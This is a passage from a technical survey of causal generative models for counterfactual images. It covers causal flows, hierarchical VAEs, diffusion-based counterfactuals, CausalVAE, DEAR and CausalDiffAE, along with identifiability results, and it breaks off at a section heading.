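With a separate network for each variable, errors can build up along a chain of causes. Javaloy, Sánchez-Martín and Valera (2023), in *Causal normalizing flows*, instead fit the whole SCM with a single flow. They illustrate the design with a chain of three variables:

x₁ = u₁, x₂ = 2x₁ + u₂, x₃ = 3x₂ + u₃.

Writing the data in terms of the noise gives x₃ = 6u₁ + 3u₂ + u₃. Here u₁ appears directly in the equation for x₃, which hides the path through x₂. Writing the noise in terms of the data gives u₃ = x₃ − 3x₂, which contains only x₃ and its parent x₂. Javaloy and colleagues therefore train the network to map data to noise and remove every connection the causal graph does not allow. With one layer, the network's dependencies match the graph by design, but adding layers can bring back unwanted dependencies.

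This network recovers the noise exactly, in a single pass, for the SCM it has learned. Generation is slower because the network computes the variables one after another. Each mechanism must also be smooth and invertible in its noise, which is reasonable for tabular data but severely restrictive for images. If these assumptions hold, the causal order is correct, and there are no hidden common causes, a flow that matches the data recovers each true noise term up to an invertible function of that term alone.

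The flow has no separate equation for each variable that we could replace, so we intervene by changing the noise. To apply do(x₂ = 5) to a case where x₁ = 1, we find the noise value that would have produced x₂ = 5, which is u₂ = 3, keep u₁ and u₃, and recompute x₃. This gives the same result as replacing the equation, but only for values that x₂ could have taken naturally. If women in the data never have moustaches, no noise value produces one, and the intervention that gives a woman a moustache is undefined.

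In a simulation with nine variables, Javaloy and colleagues compared their causal flow with CAREFL, an earlier flow that uses only the causal order of the variables. The two models fitted the data equally well, but the average counterfactual error was 0.01 for the causal flow and 0.08 for CAREFL. VACA, an autoencoder built on a graph neural network, fitted the data much worse and had an error of 0.82.

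They also used the flow to make credit decisions fairer. A decision is *counterfactually fair* if it would have been the same had the applicant's sex been different. One classifier left out sex. Another used the recovered noise terms, except the one for sex, in place of the applicant's features. Accuracy fell from 71.0% to 69.75%, while measured unfairness fell from 2.78 to zero. However, the same flow supplied both the noise terms and the counterfactual applicants for the audit. Changing an applicant's sex leaves the other noise terms unchanged by definition, so the score of zero follows from the method and is not evidence that the flow describes real applicants correctly. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) applies causal flows to *algorithmic recourse*, which works out what people could change to reverse a decision against them.

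### Hierarchical autoencoders and diffusion models

Better image quality has mostly meant recovering the noise only approximately. De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models*, point out that the 2020 autoencoder was small, worked at low resolution, and had a pixel variance close to zero. Under these conditions a VAE behaves much like a flow. They think this partly explains both why the autoencoder worked and why its random samples looked poor.

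De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues instead use a *hierarchical* VAE, which has several layers of latent variables, each dependent on the layers above it. The encoder infers a distribution at each layer, so the noise is again approximate. In one of their two versions, the prior distribution of the latent variables does not depend on the image's causes. The latent variables then count as noise, as in an ordinary SCM, but several latent codes may explain the images equally well, so abduction may return the wrong one.

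In the other version, the prior depends on the causes, which reduces this ambiguity. The latent variables z are now *mediators* rather than noise, meaning that they carry the influence of the causes to the image. If a patient's age changes, z must change too. The model therefore recovers a noise term for each layer, U = (z − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the encoder's mean and standard deviation for that layer, and uses it to infer what z would have been at the new age. This requires an extra approximation, but it lets the model separate the direct effect of age on the image from its effect through the latent variables.

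Diffusion models recover noise by running the deterministic DDIM sampler in reverse. Sanchez and Tsaftaris (2022), in *Diffusion Causal Models for Counterfactual Estimation*, did this for a class label that causes an image. They turn the image into noise, then generate a new image from it, using a classifier at each step to push the result towards the new class. The push is adjustable, but if it is too strong, the result no longer resembles the original. The method needs a second network that can classify noisy images, and, as Komanduri and colleagues note, it handles only two variables. The diffusion model also does not receive the class when it encodes the image, so the noise it recovers will generally still contain information about the class, whereas in an SCM the noise is independent of the cause.

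In *Modeling Causal Mechanisms with Diffusion Models for Interventional and Counterfactual Queries*, Chao, Blöbaum and colleagues (2023) avoid both problems by training one diffusion model per variable, with the variable's parents as inputs during encoding and decoding. This works for any causal graph without cycles. Encoding and decoding are deterministic, so the same question always gets the same answer, but recovery is exact only as the steps become infinitely small. Chao and colleagues report errors at least ten times smaller than those of CAREFL and VACA on some simulated questions, particularly where the noise does not simply add to the effect of the causes. They also argue for separate networks over the single-flow design because separate networks can train in parallel. In one experiment, theirs trained about seven times faster than CAREFL and nine times faster than VACA.

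Later systems combine these parts. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) uses flows to work out how an intervention changes the other attributes, and a diffusion model to redraw the image. Because the requested change may otherwise be too faint, it adds *guidance*, which exaggerates the attributes' influence on the generated image. A decoder with guidance is no longer the inverse of the encoder, so a clearer edit makes the result somewhat less like the original image.

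### Counterfactuals without inversion

Developers increasingly start from a large pretrained image generator. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* argues that running such a generator backwards, or *inversion*, is not the same as abduction. Inversion finds an input from which the generator approximately reproduces the image, but that input need not be a noise term in a causal model. Inversion and abduction coincide when the developer trained the generator as the causal model's image mechanism. With a pretrained generator, nothing guarantees that the recovered input is the right noise, so the paper tests a method that doesn't use inversion.

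The method comes from image editing and uses a flow-matching model, which predicts the velocity that moves an image along the path between noise and data. The causal graph still determines the new attributes. At each step, the method computes one velocity for the new attributes and another for the old ones, and moves the original image by the difference. If the attributes are unchanged, the difference is zero and the image stays exactly the same. Inversion followed by regeneration does not reproduce the image exactly, because the small errors of the two passes do not cancel.

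The paper compares the two methods on one generator trained on brain scans from ADNI, a study of ageing and Alzheimer's disease. The task was to enlarge the ventricles to the 95th percentile for size, using three slices from each of 91 people.

| | With inversion | Without inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the requested enlargement achieved | 82.1% | 46.8% |
| Difference from the original after the edit is undone | 0.4345 | 0.0470 |
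| Unstable outputs | 15 of 273 | 0 of 273 |

The second row uses LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, which is zero for identical images. A doctor who wants to see a patient's brain with larger ventricles would have to choose between an image that shows less than half of the requested enlargement and one that may also change other anatomy. For face photographs, the ranking depended on the generator. Inversion produced three of four requested attributes more reliably with a large pretrained model, but none of the four with a smaller model trained from scratch and equal computation.

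### Checking a generator against experiments

All of these models learn from observational data, and their predictions about interventions depend on the graph being right. Eslami proposes to test the predictions during training. An adversary selects an experiment, and a discriminator compares the outcome of the real experiment with the outcome that the generator predicts. The score of a generator M is its worst failure, less the cost of exposing it:

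V(M) = max_q [ d_q(M*, M) − λ · c(q) ],

where M* is the real system, q is an intervention, d_q is the distance between the two distributions of outcomes, c(q) is the cost of the experiment and λ is the weight on cost. Nobody knows d_q before running the experiment, which is why Eslami's simulation with four variables in a row chose experiments by the disagreement among the remaining candidates. After each experiment, the method discards the candidates that predicted the outcome wrongly.

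Eslami proved that when cost is ignored and the candidates include the true model, the generators with the best score are exactly those that match the real system on every permitted intervention. Only one generator has the best score if every two candidates predict different outcomes for some permitted intervention. A generator that matches the real system on every permitted intervention could still be wrong about counterfactuals, or about an experiment too dangerous to run.

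A second theorem shows that if each experiment leaves at most a fraction r of the remaining candidates, identifying the true model among N candidates takes at most log N / log(1/r) experiments, rounded up. In the four-variable simulation, the best first experiment reduces eight candidates to at most two, so r = 1/4 and two experiments are always enough. If each experiment can rule out only one candidate, the method may need nearly as many experiments as there are candidates. The simulation used linear mechanisms, and the paper does not test the method on a neural generator. If the true model is not among the candidates, the method returns the one with the smallest worst-case error, though that error may still be large.

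### Labels, the graph and hidden causes

These methods need labels, so they only work with variables that somebody has already named and measured. Pawlowski and colleagues' method needs every label both in training and when computing a counterfactual. Some of the labels they use are also measured from the very images they are supposed to cause. The brain volumes in UK Biobank, for example, come from software that outlines structures in the scans. Pawlowski and colleagues consider these measurements reasonable proxies, but the model treats any error in the outlines as real anatomy.

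A good fit does not show that the graph is correct. Kocaoglu and colleagues trained the Causal Controller on face labels with three graphs: their original, a complete graph with an arrow between every pair of labels, and the complete graph with every arrow reversed. The distance between generated and real labels (on a scale from 0 to 1) levelled off at about 0.14 with the original graph, which left out some dependencies, and fell to zero with the other two. But the reversed graph produces wrong results for interventions. If Male and Mustache were the only labels and the arrow ran from Mustache to Male, do(Mustache = 1) would produce almost only men.

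Developers can build a causal flow without the full graph, using only the causal order or a graph over groups of variables. In the credit example, Javaloy and colleagues sorted seven features into four groups and specified only the arrows between groups.

Most of these methods also assume that there are no hidden common causes. Suppose that a hidden factor H influences both X and Y, and that X has no effect on Y:

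X = H + noise, Y = H + noise,

where H and both noise terms are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. A model with the graph X → Y fits these data perfectly with the mechanism Y = 0.5X + noise. It predicts that do(X = 2) raises the mean of Y to 1, but the true mean stays at 0. Javaloy and colleagues warn that their training procedure does not check whether the recovered noise terms are independent. In this example such a check would not help, because the noise terms of the wrong model are independent too. The neural causal models of Xia and colleagues avoid the assumption by letting X and Y share a noise term. With both the shared term and the arrow in the graph, however, these data no longer determine how much X affects Y.

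## Models that learn causal variables from images

The generators described so far receive their causal variables as labels. Other models use an encoder to infer the causal variables from the pixels. An SCM links these latent variables to one another, and a decoder turns them back into an image. A trained model of this kind can be used to answer counterfactual questions about unlabelled images.

Images alone do not determine these latent variables. The survey by Komanduri and colleagues shows this with an image of only two pixels, x₁ and x₂. Let ε₁ and ε₂ be independent Gaussians with variance 1. In one model, z₂ influences z₁:

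z₁ = −z₂ + ε₁, z₂ = ε₂, x₁ = −2z₁ + 3z₂, x₂ = z₁ − 4z₂

In the other, the two latent variables are independent:

z₁ = ε₁, z₂ = ε₂, x₁ = −5z₁ + 2z₂, x₂ = 5z₁ − z₂

Both models give the pixels variances of 29 and 26 and a covariance of −27, so they generate the same images. Even an unlimited number of images could not show whether an arrow connects z₂ to z₁. Most models of this kind therefore need labels during training, and several also need the causal graph.

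### The pendulum and the faces

*CausalVAE* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced a set of test images that later papers reuse. Each shows a pendulum, a light and the pendulum's shadow. The pendulum's angle and the light's position are independent, and each affects the shadow's length and position. The set has about 7,000 images, with labels for all four variables. A second set, called Flow, shows a ball in a cup of water with a hole in the cup. The ball's size affects the water level, and the water level and the hole's position together determine how the water flows out.

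For real images, Yang and colleagues used two groups of CelebA labels: gender, smiling, open eyes and open mouth in the first, and age, gender, baldness and beard in the second. The pendulum's true causal graph is defined by its simulator, but the researchers relied on their own judgement to decide what counted as the true graph for the faces.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning*, built a version of the pendulum data with parallel light. Their equations for the shadow simplify to

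length = 9.5 · (sin θ + cos θ / tan φ)

midpoint = 10 + 4.75 sin θ − (11 − 4.75 cos θ) / tan φ

where θ is the pendulum's angle from the vertical and φ is the light's angle above the ground. They also added random measurement noise to the shadow.

Suppose θ is 60° and φ is 45°. The equations give a shadow length of 13.0 and a midpoint of 5.5. If the shadow in the image is 13.2 long, the noise in its length is 0.2. To see the same scene with the pendulum horizontal, we set θ to 90° and keep the noise. The length becomes 9.5 + 0.2 = 9.7, the midpoint moves to about 3.8 plus its own noise, and the light stays where it was. Setting the shadow's length to 5 instead would leave the pendulum and the light unchanged, so the picture would violate the laws of projection. A model that has learned the right variables and arrows should reproduce both results from the image alone.

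### CausalVAE

The encoder in CausalVAE maps an image to a vector ε with one noise term per causal variable. A *causal layer* then turns the noise into causal variables z by means of a linear SCM,

z = Aᵀz + ε,

where the entry A_ji is the strength of the arrow from z_j to z_i. Subtracting Aᵀz from both sides gives (I − Aᵀ)z = ε, and therefore

z = (I − Aᵀ)⁻¹ε.

The inverse exists if the graph has no cycles. We can then order the variables so that each depends only on earlier ones, which makes I − Aᵀ triangular with ones on its diagonal.

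A linear layer can only approximate how the length of the pendulum's shadow depends on the angles of the pendulum and the light. Turning the pendulum from 60° to 90° shortens the shadow by 3.5 units when the light is at 45°, but by 7.0 units when the light is at 30°. If the latent variables were the angles and the shadow's length themselves, a linear equation would predict the same change in both cases.

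A second layer, the *mask layer*, recomputes each variable from its parents:

z_i = g_i(A_i ∘ z) + ε_i

Here A_i lists the strengths of the arrows into z_i, and ∘ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, which sets every variable that is not a parent of z_i to zero. The function g_i is mildly nonlinear, which Yang and colleagues found made the results more stable.

Interventions also happen in the mask layer. To change the pendulum's angle, the user fixes its latent variable both before and after the layer. The layer computes new values for the shadow, and the decoder generates the image. As written, the equation changes only a variable's direct effects in one pass. This is enough for the pendulum, but in Flow the ball affects the outflow only through the water level, so changing the outflow would take a second pass.

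Yang and colleagues use the labels u in two ways. They give each latent variable a Gaussian prior centred on its label, which ties it to a named concept. They also use the labels to learn the arrows, by choosing A so that each label can be predicted from the labels of its parents. Without a further constraint, every variable could simply predict itself. They therefore require that

H(A) = tr[(I + k · A ∘ A)ⁿ] − n = 0,

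where n is the number of variables and k is a positive constant. The trace adds up the paths that lead from a variable back to itself. For two variables with arrows of strength a and b in opposite directions, and k = 1, H equals 2a²b², which is zero only if at least one arrow is missing. Because H is a smooth function of A, gradient descent can push it towards zero.

CausalVAE learns its graph mainly from the labels rather than the images. Yang and colleagues first train the graph's adjacency matrix A for ten epochs on the labels u alone, minimising the average of ‖u − Aᵀu‖² while the rest of the model stays fixed. The learned graph matched their own graph for the smiling faces and was "almost correct" for the bearded ones.

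In general, this fit cannot determine the direction of an arrow. For the earlier Gaussian pair, whose variances are equal, the error is 1.36 in either direction. If the variances differ, the error is lower when the arrow starts at the variable with the smaller variance, so changing the units could reverse which direction fits better. Yang and colleagues argue that the nonlinear functions in the mask layer and the non-Gaussian labels make the graph identifiable, but a linear least-squares fit uses neither.

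The labels also seem to account for most of the match between latent variables and concepts. Yang and colleagues measured this match with the maximal information coefficient, which is 100% when one quantity fully determines the other.

| Model | Pendulum | Flow |
|---|---|---|
| CausalVAE | 95.1% | 72.1% |
| Labels but no causal layer | 93.8% | 75.5% |
| CausalVAE without labels or mask layer | 21.2% | 22.8% |

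The causal layer made more difference to interventions. In the model without one, changing a shadow variable sometimes had no visible effect on the image. Komanduri and colleagues add in their survey that the coefficient does not show whether a latent variable also contains information about other concepts.

### SCM-VAE and nonlinear mechanisms

SCM-VAE, which Komanduri and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces the linear causal layer with nonlinear mechanisms of the form z_i = g(A_i ∘ z) + ε_i. Such a mechanism can make the effect of the pendulum's angle depend on the light's position. In CausalVAE's prior, the latent variables are independent given the labels, whereas in SCM-VAE the prior for each variable also depends on the labels of its parents.

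SCM-VAE requires the developer to supply the causal graph as a matrix A of zeros and ones, and it learns only the mechanisms. A successor from the same group, ICM-VAE, computes each variable as z_i = α · ε_i + β, where neural networks compute α and β from the variable's parents. The parents can therefore affect a variable's spread as well as its mean.

### Why independent latent variables conflict with the labels

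An ordinary VAE assumes that its latent variables are independent. Shen and colleagues proved that this assumption can prevent a model from separating causally related factors, even with labels for all of them.

Suppose smiling and mouth opening are Gaussian scores with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. An encoder that reproduces both scores exactly has no label error, but its outputs also have a correlation of 0.8, whereas the correlation is zero under the prior. The *generative loss*, which measures this mismatch, is then at least −½ ln(1 − 0.8²), or about 0.51. Another encoder could mix the two scores until its outputs were independent. This would reduce the generative loss to zero, but the squared label error would be at least 0.42.

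If training multiplies the label error by a weight λ, the mixed encoder has the lower total loss when 0.42λ < 0.51, which means λ is below about 1.2. A larger λ reduces the mixing but never eliminates it in this example, because a very small amount of mixing always lowers the generative loss by more than it raises the label error.

Shen and colleagues prove that, for causally related factors in general, an entangled encoder achieves a lower training loss than a disentangled one whenever λ is below some threshold. They note that nobody can estimate this threshold in real applications, and that a very large λ makes the generative model hard to train.

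### DEAR

Shen and colleagues' own method, DEAR, replaces the independent prior with an SCM:

z = f((I − Aᵀ)⁻¹h(ε))

The functions f and h act on each variable separately, and f is invertible. Applying f⁻¹ to both sides gives f⁻¹(z) = Aᵀf⁻¹(z) + h(ε), so the variables follow a linear SCM once f⁻¹ has rescaled them. Since this prior allows smiling and mouth opening to be correlated, the same encoder can minimise both losses. The SCM covers only the factors of interest. For CelebA, at most six of the model's 100 latent variables belong to the SCM, and the others account for everything else in the picture.

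DEAR trains its encoder and generator together with a discriminator that takes an image and its latent variables as input, instead of an image alone. These pairs are either a real image with the latent variables that the encoder infers from it, or latent variables drawn from the SCM with the image that the generator makes from them. The discriminator learns to estimate the log of the ratio between the densities of the two kinds of pair, and DEAR uses the discriminator's gradients to update the encoder, the generator and the SCM so that the two kinds become harder to tell apart. This adversarial method is necessary because the generative loss cannot be computed directly.

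The full loss is

L = KL( q(x, z) ‖ p(x, z) ) + λ · L_label,

where q describes the encoder's pairs, p describes the generator's, and L_label penalises differences between the labels and the corresponding latent variables. Shen and colleagues set λ to 5. The first term needs no labels, so DEAR can learn from unlabelled images as well. Its performance on prediction tasks fell as the labels became fewer, but it stayed ahead of the competing VAEs even with labels for only 0.1% of the training faces, or 162 images.

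DEAR lets a user change a cause with or without changing its effects. In Shen and colleagues' examples, intervening on smiling also opens the mouth, but changing smiling while holding every other variable fixed does not affect the mouth. Intervening on gender and baldness together produced images of bald women, which the training data did not contain. A later section describes experiments in which DEAR's features also made classifiers more robust when a spurious correlation from training no longer held.

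### How much of the graph DEAR recovers

DEAR needs the developer to supply the true graph, a *super-graph* that contains all the true arrows and some false ones, or at least a *causal ordering*, in which no variable can affect an earlier one. Given the true graph, DEAR learned arrow strengths with plausible signs. For example, smiling made an open mouth more likely, and being male made wearing make-up less likely.

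For the pendulum, Shen and colleagues supplied only the ordering of the four variables, which allows six arrows, two more than the true graph has. During training, the strengths of the two false arrows, from the pendulum to the light and from the shadow's position to its length, shrank almost to zero. A version of GraphVAE, an earlier model, received the same ordering and labels, but it kept the false arrow from the pendulum to the light and missed the true one from the light to the shadow's position.

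The harder test used six face attributes: youth, gender, receding hairline, make-up, chubbiness and eye bags. Given a super-graph, DEAR essentially recovered the researchers' graph after they removed the weak arrows. Given only the ordering, which allows 15 arrows, it removed most of the false ones but learned a strong false arrow from youth to gender. Shen and colleagues suspect that the way the photographs were selected made the two attributes correlated. A model with this arrow would change some people's gender when used to make them older.

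Even the ordering helps a lot, since it fixes the direction of every possible arrow. For the Gaussian pair, the only remaining question would be whether the one permitted arrow has zero strength. But an ordering does not rule out hidden common causes. Shen and colleagues give the example of staying up late, which might make a person look chubby and also cause eye bags.

### CausalDiffAE

Komanduri, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Diffusion Autoencoders*, attach a diffusion decoder to a causal encoder of this kind. Their model, CausalDiffAE, works as follows:

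1. The encoder maps the image to one noise term per causal variable.
2. Neural mechanisms, arranged according to a known graph, turn the noise terms into causal variables.
3. The diffusion network receives these variables at every step as it turns a noisy image x_T into a clean one.

The causal variables represent the labelled concepts, and x_T represents the remaining details, such as handwriting style. To generate a counterfactual, the decoder starts from the same x_T but receives the changed causal variables.

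The paper describes x_T as a deterministic encoding of the original image, but its published algorithm obtains x_T by adding random noise to that image. After enough noise, little of the original remains, so the algorithm as printed may preserve the labelled concepts better than the image's other details.

Komanduri and colleagues compared CausalDiffAE with CausalVAE and with DisDiffAE, which uses a diffusion decoder and labels but no causal mechanisms. They changed the pendulum's angle and used separately trained networks to estimate all four variables from the resulting images. The table gives the average absolute errors.

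| Variable | CausalVAE | DisDiffAE | CausalDiffAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum angle | 24.86 | 0.668 | 0.297 |
| Light position | 34.20 | 0.656 | 0.045 |
| Shadow length | 1.946 | 0.550 | 0.136 |
| Shadow position | 52.52 | 0.474 | 0.146 |

DisDiffAE is a better comparison than CausalVAE for judging the causal mechanisms, because CausalVAE also has a weaker decoder. DisDiffAE has no arrows, so it cannot move the shadow when the pendulum moves, which helps explain the last two rows. But its error for the light, which should not move, is about fifteen times as large as CausalDiffAE's. Missing arrows cannot explain that difference, so some of CausalDiffAE's advantage must come from elsewhere. On the digits whose thickness affects their brightness, changing the thickness gave brightness errors of 0.50 for CausalDiffAE and 0.79 for DisDiffAE, while the thickness errors were almost equal.

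CausalDiffAE also scored 0.999 for disentanglement on the pendulum images, against 0.885 for CausalVAE, on a scale where 1 means each latent variable captures a single factor. It scored 0.996 on the digit images when only a fifth of them were labeled. The paper claims that causal models are robust to distribution shifts under interventions, but its experiments test disentanglement and the accuracy of counterfactuals, not performance under a shift.

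*FlexCausal* (Jin, Tao and Zhai, 2026) represents each concept by several numbers that may be correlated, and uses normalizing flows to learn noise distributions that need not be Gaussian. During training, a consistency check encodes each generated counterfactual image again and penalizes the model if the intended variable has the wrong value, its effects do not follow the mechanisms, or any other variable has changed. Because the check uses the model's own encoder, it could miss errors that the encoder and decoder share.

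### What the developer supplies and what the model learns

*CausalVAE* is the only one of these five models that starts without any information about the arrows.

| Model | Labels | Graph | What training determines |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalVAE | All causal variables | None | Arrows (mainly from the labels), mechanisms, encoder |
| SCM-VAE | All causal variables | Full graph | Mechanisms, encoder |
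| DEAR | All causal variables, for as few as 0.1% of faces | Ordering, super-graph or full graph | Which permitted arrows to keep, their strengths, encoder |
| CausalDiffAE | All causal variables, for as few as 20% of digits | Full graph | Mechanisms, encoder |
| FlexCausal | All causal variables | Full graph | Mechanisms, noise distributions, encoder |

None of the five learns which concepts to represent, because the labels specify them. *Learning Latent Structural Causal Models* (2022) similarly describes earlier work on CelebA and the pendulum as assuming "complete access to the causal variables".

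Some recent work uses fewer labelled variables. *Towards Causal Representation Learning with Observable Sources as Auxiliaries* (2025) labels only the pendulum's angle and the light's position, leaving both shadow variables unlabelled. The number of latent variables still comes from the causal graph. The decoder generates a full-size image from each latent variable and averages the images. The researchers varied the unlabelled variables, inspected the resulting images, and concluded that the model had separated the factors.

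*Causal-Adapter* (2025), which adapts a text-to-image diffusion model, relaxes the need for a known graph. It compares a correct graph, an incorrect graph and no SCM on the pendulum images. Without an SCM, interventions could still change the shadow, because the shadow is strongly correlated with the pendulum and the light in the training data. A shadow that moves with the pendulum is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a causal mechanism. A more informative test is to change one variable and check that its causes, and anything else it should not affect, stay the same. An ordinary diffusion model conditioned on the labels failed such a test in Komanduri and colleagues' experiments, because moving the light also changed the pendulum's angle. In a further experiment, *Causal-Adapter* learned the graph during training, and the learned graph converged towards the true one.

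*Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) proposes an autoencoder intended to learn causal variables without labels. The encoder maps an image directly to these variables. The noise for each variable is its value minus the value predicted from its parents, ε_i = z_i − f_i(parents). The model's counterfactuals include indirect effects, which a single pass through CausalVAE's mask layer leaves out. After training without labels, someone still has to work out which latent variable represents the shadow.

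Another approach replaces labels with pairs of images that show the same scene before and after an intervention. *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (2022) trains a causally structured VAE on such pairs, with no labels for which variable changed, and proves that under certain assumptions the pairs are enough to identify the causal variables and their mechanisms.

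## What theorems say can and cannot be recovered

A quantity is *identifiable* if the available data and assumptions allow only one value for it. For causal generative models, one question is whether images determine the causal variables behind them. A second is whether the data determine counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened in a particular case, when every variable is labeled and the causal graph is correct. The two questions need separate answers because a model can have the right variables and still give the wrong counterfactuals.

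### Why images alone do not determine the latent variables

Suppose that two independent factors, age and lighting, account for all the differences between a set of portraits. We measure both on scales where they are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, call them z₁ and z₂, and rotate them by 45 degrees:

w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, w₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

The new variables are also independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. A decoder that undoes the rotation and then applies the original decoder therefore produces the same portraits from w as the original does from z. But raising w₁ makes a face both older and more brightly lit. No collection of portraits can show whether a model has learned z or w.

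*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that this problem arises for any two or more independent factors with a probability density, Gaussian or not. Infinitely many invertible functions mix every factor into every new variable and leave the distribution unchanged. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that even infinite data would not solve the problem. The proof covers only independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. Causal relations add a further ambiguity, because a model could use the SCM's independent noise terms as its latent variables and leave out the causal arrows.

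The theorem does not rule out success in practice, since a training method may happen to favour the true factors over other solutions that fit equally well. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven data sets. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to pick out the good models without labels.

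### What labels and groups of data add

Data from more than one group can break the symmetry. Suppose age has variance 4 instead of 1 in a second group of portraits. Age and lighting are still independent in that group, but w₁ and w₂ have a covariance of −1.5. A learner that requires independent latent variables in both groups can therefore reject w.

*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) applies this idea to VAEs. Independent component analysis (ICA) is the task of recovering independent sources from their mixtures. According to the paper, identifiability requires either restricting the decoder, for example to linear functions, or constraining the distribution of the latent variables. The usual constraint is that the latent variables are independent given an additional observed variable. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022)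 explains that this variable can be a class label or the past values of a time series.

One class label per image provides much less information than the full set of labels CausalVAE and DEAR use. But the independence assumption is hard to accept for variables that influence one another. Smiling tends to open the mouth in every group of portraits, so smiling and mouth opening would remain dependent however we divided the data.

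### How many interventions the causal variables need

Interventions can separate variables that are causally related. In the two-pixel example from the previous section, z₂ influences z₁ in the first model and the latent variables are independent in the second, yet the pixels have the same distribution in both. Suppose an experiment reduces the variance of z₂ from 1 to 1/4. In the first model, the pixels then have variances of 10.25 and 7.25 and a covariance of −8.25. The second model gives the same values if the experiment reduced the variance of that model's z₁, so this result does not distinguish the two models.

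A second experiment removes the influence of z₂ on z₁, so that z₁ = ε₁. The first model now gives x₁ a variance of 13 and x₂ a variance of 17. The second model cannot produce these variances, because its pixels are x₁ = −5z₁ + 2z₂ and x₂ = 5z₁ − z₂, so x₁ always varies at least as much as x₂.

*Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) proved a general version of this result. It assumes that the mechanisms are linear, the data are a one-to-one linear function of the latent variables, and each experiment changes one latent variable. Ordinary data plus one perfect intervention on each latent variable are then enough to recover the graph and the variables, except for the variables' order and scale. A perfect intervention removes the influence of a variable's causes but, unlike do(X = x), may leave the variable random. In the worst case, one intervention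 per latent variable is also necessary. Soft interventions are enough to determine which variables are upstream of which, but not which influences are direct.

The experimenter does not need to know which variable each experiment changed. The inverse of the data's covariance matrix changes by a matrix of rank one if the changed variable has no causes, and of rank two otherwise, so the variables at the top of the graph can be found first. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (Leyes Carreno, Meroni and Seigal, 2024) extended the theorem to cases with more latent variables than observed ones, with the same number of interventions.

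Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, make no assumptions about the graph or the form of the mechanisms, but require the image to be a polynomial function of the latent variables. Their argument has two steps:

1. An autoencoder with a polynomial decoder of the right degree reconstructs the images perfectly. Its latent variables must then be linear mixtures of the true ones. If they were quadratic functions, for instance, a quadratic decoder would produce fourth powers, which the real images do not contain.
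2. In the data from an experiment that fixes one true variable, one of the encoder's outputs must also stay constant. The other true variables still vary, so this output cannot contain any of them.

One do-intervention per variable is therefore enough. The second step can be done without an experiment, for example by selecting photographs in which everyone is 40 years old, as long as the other variables still vary freely. This recovers the variables but not the arrows between them.

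For other smooth decoders, Ahuja and colleagues need several interventions per variable, each fixing it at a different value, and recovery is only approximate. They tested this on pictures of two balls whose positions followed a nonlinear SCM. The average correlation between learned and true variables rose from 35% with one intervention per variable to 65% with three, 77% with five and 82% with seven, then levelled off at 81% with nine.

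*Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) allows any smooth, invertible decoder and mechanisms of any form, but assumes that the number of latent variables is known. Its theorem for two variables uses data without interventions and one perfect intervention on each variable, and assumes that the new mechanisms are not fine-tuned to the old ones. Its theorem for any number of variables uses two different perfect interventions on each. The learner must know which pairs of data sets share a target, but does not need to know what the target is.

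The table compares the requirements, using the pendulum's four variables as an example. The totals include one data set without interventions, except in the last row, where the theorem does not need one.

| Mechanisms | Decoder | Interventions per variable | Data sets for four variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | One perfect | 5 |
| Any | Polynomial | One do-intervention | 5 |
| Any | Smooth and invertible | Several do-interventions, for approximate recovery | More than 5 |
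| Any with smooth densities | Smooth and invertible | Two perfect | 8 |

Some ambiguity remains even then. Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that no interventional data can determine the scale of each variable, or the order of the variables beyond what the graph fixes. For example, a model might learn how strongly age influences the size of the ventricles but not how many years one unit of its age variable represents. It could not predict the exact result of making someone ten years older without that scale.

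All four rows also assume that an image determines its latent variables, which fails when one object hides another. Interventions are easy in a simulator and sometimes possible in a laboratory. Squires and colleagues give the example of exposing cells to different small molecules. A perfect intervention would be a molecule that completely disrupts one cellular mechanism and affects no other, though they do not expect every molecule to be so selective. But nobody can assign ages to patients at random, or set the length of the pendulum's shadow independently. Labels or selected subsets of images are more realistic than interventions for such variables.

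### Two coins with opposite counterfactuals

Now suppose that we have all the labels and the correct graph. Let X be a treatment (1 if the patient received it), Y the outcome (1 if the patient recovered), and U a fair coin that is independent of X and comes up 0 or 1. Two models are possible:

- Model A: Y = U for both values of X.
- Model B: Y = U when X = 0, and Y = 1 − U when X = 1.

In both models, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover, and a randomised trial gives the same result. But the treatment affects nobody in model A, while in model B it cures half of the patients and prevents the other half from recovering.

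An untreated patient who recovered has X = 0 and Y = 1, so U must be 1 in both models. With treatment, this patient would still have recovered according to model A, but not according to model B. The models also give opposite answers for the other three combinations of treatment and outcome. If some patients follow model A and the rest follow model B, the probability that this patient would have recovered with treatment can be anything from 0 to 1.

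*Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* (Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman, 2023) gives a continuous version as a warning to users of models like that of Pawlowski and colleagues. In both of its models, the noise U is uniform between 0 and 1, and a treated patient's outcome is Y = U. An untreated patient's outcome is U − 1 in the first model and −U in the second, and both are uniform between −1 and 0. If an untreated patient's outcome is −0.2, the outcome with treatment would have been 0.8 under the first model and 0.2 under the second. Because both models fit the data equally well, training based only on fit does not favor either one.

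### When the outcome is a single number

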